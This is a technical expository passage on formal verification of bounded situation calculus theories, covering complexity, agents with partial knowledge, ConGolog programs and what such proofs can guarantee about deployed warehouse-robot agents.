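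The difference matters when an owner wants to check a property under an assumption about the whole run, such as "if no shipped box ever returns, the robot never handles the same box twice". De Giacomo and colleagues had noted that first-order CTL cannot single out the runs that satisfy such an assumption. First-order LTL can, but no algorithm can verify it in every case. In *Verification and Monitoring for First-Order LTL with Persistence-Preserving Quantification*, Calvanese, De Giacomo and colleagues (2022) made LTL verification decidable on bounded systems by again requiring quantified objects to persist. That requirement excludes the assumption about returning boxes, because a shipped box does not persist.

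## What the guarantee costs, how far it extends, and what it says about deployed agents

The verification procedure halts for every bounded theory, but it may take a very long time because the problem is EXPTIME-complete. This means that an algorithm can solve it in exponential time, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem solvable in exponential time. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so verification has none either.

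### Where the exponential cost comes from

De Giacomo and colleagues proved that verification takes at most exponential time when the initial situation is fully known. They measure the size of the input by the number of objects that can be live at once, and assume that the rest of the theory is no larger than this number and that no fluent takes more than a fixed number of arguments. The limit on arguments matters because m names form m² pairs, m³ triples and so on. A state is a choice of which tuples are facts, so a fluent with two arguments allows up to 2^(m²) choices. With a fixed number of arguments, the number of states is at most exponential in a polynomial of m. The procedure explores each state once, and its total time is also exponential.

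De Giacomo and colleagues encoded alternating Turing machines as bounded theories to show that no algorithm can avoid exponential time in general. An ordinary Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. An alternating machine can have several possible next moves, and each of its control states is labeled "and", "or" or "accept". The machine accepts from an "or" state if at least one next move leads to acceptance, and from an "and" state if every next move does. Deciding whether such a machine accepts its input is EXPTIME-complete when the machine is limited to a polynomial amount of tape.

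In the encoding, fluents represent the symbol in each cell, the position of the machine's head and its control state. Two further fluents, which never change, contain the machine's rules and labels. There is one action type, which makes a move. The theory is bounded because the tape has a fixed length and each cell contains one symbol. The machine accepts exactly when the initial situation satisfies this formula, where Accept, And and Or are true if the current control state has that label:

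µZ.(Accept ∨ (And ∧ [−]Z) ∨ (Or ∧ ⟨−⟩Z))

The encoding needs only finitely many objects, namely the cells, symbols, control states and directions of movement. So the exponential complexity already arises for finite systems described by axioms, and allowing an endless supply of new objects does not put the problem in a harder class.

The worst-case estimate can be far too high for a particular theory. In the warehouse with one storage location, the limit of 25 names allows 625 facts for At and 25 for IsLoc. These 650 facts have 2^650 combinations, a number with 196 digits, while the abstraction has four states. Most combinations are impossible in the warehouse, for example those with several boxes at the dock.

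Larger warehouses do take a lot of computation to verify, however. With k storage locations and a dock, each of the k + 1 places can be full or empty, and the robot can bring about every combination. Formulas can name the places, so each combination must have its own state. A warehouse with 30 places therefore needs more than a billion states. Some model checkers represent large sets of states by formulas instead of listing them, which often helps, but the worst-case result applies to them too.

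### Agents that know only some of the facts

The owner may not know exactly what is in the warehouse at the start. A property then follows from the theory if it is true for every initial situation that fits the known facts. There may be infinitely many such situations, but in a bounded theory there are only finitely many up to renaming. De Giacomo and colleagues list every pattern of facts over a large enough fixed set of objects and keep those that satisfy the initial axioms. They then build an abstraction for each remaining pattern and check the property on every abstraction. There are at most exponentially many patterns, so under the same assumptions the total time is still exponential.

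Suppose the owner of the small warehouse knows that the dock is empty, but not whether SL1 contains a box. Any box could be in SL1, but up to renaming there are only two possible initial situations, the states Empty and Storage. The robot can empty the warehouse from either state, so it follows from what the owner knows that the robot can do this. "SL1 is empty" is true only in Empty, so neither it nor its negation follows.

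A property of this kind can hold in every possible initial situation even when the agent has no usable plan for achieving it. For example, a robot may face two doors, exactly one of which is unlocked, and be able to go through only that one. In either case one action takes the robot to the other side, but it cannot choose that action if it does not know which door is unlocked. De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues (2015), in *Progression and Verification of Situation Calculus Agents with Bounded Beliefs*, therefore studied online executions, in which the agent performs only actions that its beliefs imply are possible. They assumed that these beliefs are true, though perhaps incomplete.

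One of their examples is a factory with an item that is either heavy or fragile. One robot can move heavy items and another can move fragile ones. If a robot tries to move the wrong kind, nothing happens. The agent in control doesn't know which kind the item is, so it can't rely on one robot to bring it to the dock. But it can tell both robots to try, one after the other. The agent then knows that the item is at the dock and that it can ship the item.

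To check such plans by algorithm, De Giacomo and colleagues needed to update the agent's beliefs after each action. This update, called progression, replaces the description of the initial situation with a description of the new one, so the agent can discard the history. In general, progression requires second-order logic, which can quantify over relations as well as objects, but they proved that first-order logic is enough for bounded theories. The initial description is equivalent to a finite list of alternatives, each a complete pattern of facts, and one can update each alternative separately. If the agent believes that the dock is empty and that SL1 contains either Box1 or nothing, then after Box2 arrives at the dock, it believes that Box2 is there, and its belief about SL1 is unchanged.

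Each state in the resulting transition system describes what the agent believes instead of giving a complete set of facts. There are again finitely many states up to renaming, so verification of online executions is decidable. The formulas can express that the agent will be able to reach a situation in which it knows that the warehouse is empty, but they cannot refer to the same unnamed object in different situations.

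De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, in *LTL Verification of Online Executions with Sensing in Bounded Situation Calculus* (2014), allowed the agent to gain information by sensing. When the agent reasons about the future, it considers every sensing result consistent with its beliefs. They proved that progression still needs only first-order logic and that verification of first-order LTL is decidable in this setting. The later proof that first-order LTL is undecidable even for very small states does not contradict this result, because it relies on formulas that compare objects across situations, which the 2014 paper excludes.

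### Bounding what an agent considers possible

These results bound the number of facts in each situation the agent considers possible. *Bounded Epistemic Situation Calculus Theories* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi, 2013) uses a stricter condition. A theory is e-bounded by b if, for each fluent, there are always fewer than b tuples for which the agent thinks the fluent may hold. The paper also adds a knowledge operator to the language, so that formulas can express what the agent knows as well as what is true. Verification is decidable for e-bounded theories in a µ-calculus that includes this operator.

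Their main example is a hunter looking for a monster in a dungeon with 64 squares. The monster is in one square, but at first the hunter thinks it could be in any of the 63 squares other than the hunter's own, so the e-bound must allow for all 63. The hunter can keep visiting new dungeons forever, and the theory stays e-bounded because the hunter forgets each dungeon on entering the next.

If an agent knows that SL1 contains exactly one box but has no idea which, each possible situation has only one fact about the contents of SL1. The online approach can handle this case, but the theory is not e-bounded, because the agent considers infinitely many boxes possible.

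De Giacomo and colleagues also give a condition that should guarantee an e-bound. The agent's initial knowledge must be e-bounded, and the axioms about the world must keep every bounded starting situation bounded. This is sufficient if the agent can always tell which action has occurred, because the agent starts with finitely many alternative sets of facts, each action turns each set into one new set, and sensing can only eliminate some.

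The theorem also covers actions that the agent cannot tell apart, but it does not hold for them. Suppose a worker keeps bringing new boxes to SL1, which always contains one box. Each time, the worker either swaps the new box for the old one or takes the new one away. The agent sees which box the worker brings but not which one stays. After n visits, the agent thinks any of n + 1 boxes could be in SL1, so no fixed e-bound holds, even though SL1 never contains more than one box. The hunter example avoids this problem because the monster can only be in one of 64 squares.

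### Checking a program instead of everything that could happen

A basic action theory describes every action that could occur, whereas a robot usually runs a program that selects some of them. ConGolog is a programming language whose basic steps are the actions of an action theory. Its programs can test conditions, repeat steps, run in parallel and choose between alternatives. They can also pick an object, which the language writes as πx. This program repeatedly lets a box arrive and ships it again:

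while True do πx.(arrive(x); ship(x))

If the warehouse starts empty, SL1 stays empty in every run of this program. But the theory also allows the robot to move a box into SL1, so "SL1 is always empty" is false for the theory. Checking the theory alone would therefore give the wrong answer for the program. However, a proof that something never happens in any executable situation also applies to the program, because the program performs only possible actions.

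Programs add another source of infinity. In ConGolog's original definition, the program that remains after Box1 arrives begins with ship(Box1), and after Box2 arrives it begins with ship(Box2), so an endless supply of boxes produces infinitely many remaining programs. In *Verifying ConGolog Programs on Bounded Situation Calculus Theories* (2016), De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues kept the program variable x, which holds the box, in the remaining program and stored its value separately. The remaining program then begins with ship(x) whichever box arrived. Each program has finitely many such remainders and a fixed number of variables, so the combined state is still bounded.

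They proved that verification is decidable for ConGolog programs over bounded theories. The result excludes recursive procedures and programs that can start an unlimited number of parallel copies of themselves, because both may need unlimited memory even without any data.

The published procedure for building the abstraction needs a small correction. It merges two states if their remaining programs are the same and their facts match up to renaming, but it does not compare the values of the program's variables. Suppose Box1 is at the dock, Box2 is in SL1 and the remaining program is ship(x). The program can continue if x is Box1, but it is stuck if x is Box2. To keep these states separate, the procedure must also match the variables' values under the same renaming. The abstraction still has finitely many states after this change.

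Their formula for "the program terminates on every run" also needs care. It is µZ.(Final ∨ [−]Z), where Final is true if the program may stop. When no action is possible, [−]Z is automatically true, so the formula counts a stuck robot as one that has finished. Adding the condition that some action is possible corrects this:

µZ.(Final ∨ (⟨−⟩True ∧ [−]Z))

For many programs, De Giacomo and colleagues can avoid a separate procedure by building the program into the action theory. They add a fluent that records the remaining program and the values of its variables, and they make an action possible only if the program allows it. This works for temporal properties if the actions performed so far always determine the remaining program. That condition holds for a program that performs *a* and then chooses between *b* and *c*, but not for one that first chooses between "*a* then *b*" and "*a* then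 *c*", because after *a* the remaining program could be either *b* or *c*. For a program of the second kind, the combined theory can still show whether it can produce a given sequence of actions, but gives wrong answers about what the program is already committed to.

### From a verified theory to a working agent

De Giacomo and colleagues consider verification important because autonomous agents must behave as their users require. Their theorems concern action theories and programs, and they do not claim to have verified a deployed agent. The 2016 article left developing a verification tool for the situation calculus to future work. The several existing tools it listed for checking agents either handled finite-state systems or relied on theorem proving, with no guarantee of an answer.

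To conclude from these theorems that a deployed agent will behave well, one needs five premises:

- Someone has written an explicit action theory.
- The theory describes the world correctly.
- The theory is bounded.
- The formula expresses what the owner wants.
- The agent acts as the theory or program describes.

The theorems assume that the theory exists, and the boundedness test can check a given bound if the initial situation is within it. The theorems then guarantee a correct answer about whether the formula follows from the theory. The other three premises need separate evidence.

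If all five premises hold, the check gives a much stronger guarantee than testing could. A test of the warehouse robot covers one sequence of actions with particular boxes, while the check on four states covers every sequence with any boxes. The check can also be useful when the theory is only roughly right. For example, it shows that the robot cannot clear SL1 in one step when the small warehouse is full, and a real warehouse with this layout would have the same problem.

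The theory may leave out things that happen in the real world. In the warehouse theory, every move succeeds, but a real robot sometimes drops a box. Actions in Reiter's situation calculus have only one outcome, so to represent this a modeller could add a separate action for dropping a box, or make the outcome of a move depend on facts the agent does not know. Either method covers only the failures the modeller has thought of.

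A formula can also be true without expressing what the owner wants. CanEmpty, the property that the robot can still empty the warehouse, is always true in the small warehouse. However, ⟨−⟩ means that some action is possible, regardless of who chooses it, so CanEmpty is true even if the robot succeeds only when no new boxes arrive. Suppose the robot and a supplier take turns, and the supplier delivers a box whenever the dock is free. When the warehouse is full, the robot can only ship the box at the dock, and the supplier then fills the dock again, so the warehouse never becomes empty.

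If the theory includes a fluent for whose turn it is, the owner can ask whether the robot can empty the warehouse whatever the supplier does:

µZ.(Empty ∨ (RobotTurn ∧ ⟨−⟩Z) ∨ (SupplierTurn ∧ [−]Z))

This assumes the supplier always has an action available, such as waiting. The formula has the same structure as the one for alternating Turing machines, with the robot choosing in the "or" states and the supplier in the "and" states.

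How closely the agent must match the theory depends on the property being verified. A proof that no location ever contains two items applies to any controller that performs only possible actions, however it chooses them. But a proof that the robot can empty the warehouse does not show that it will. Showing what the robot will do requires a description of how it chooses its actions, such as a ConGolog program.

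An agent that learned its behaviour from data usually comes with neither an action theory nor such a program. A modeller could still write a theory of the warehouse and leave the choice of actions open. If separate control software blocked every action the theory rules out, a proof that something never happens would apply to the learned agent too. This guarantee would depend on the theory and the control software being right, but not on understanding how the agent makes decisions.

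This approach is harder to apply to an agent that operates a computer by writing commands in free text. A bounded theory has finitely many action types, so the text of a command would have to be treated as an object, like a box. The decidability proof requires objects outside the active domain to be interchangeable, but commands are not, since one may list files and another delete them. The modeller would first have to sort the commands into finitely many action types with known effects, and a misclassified command could make the proof inapplicable.
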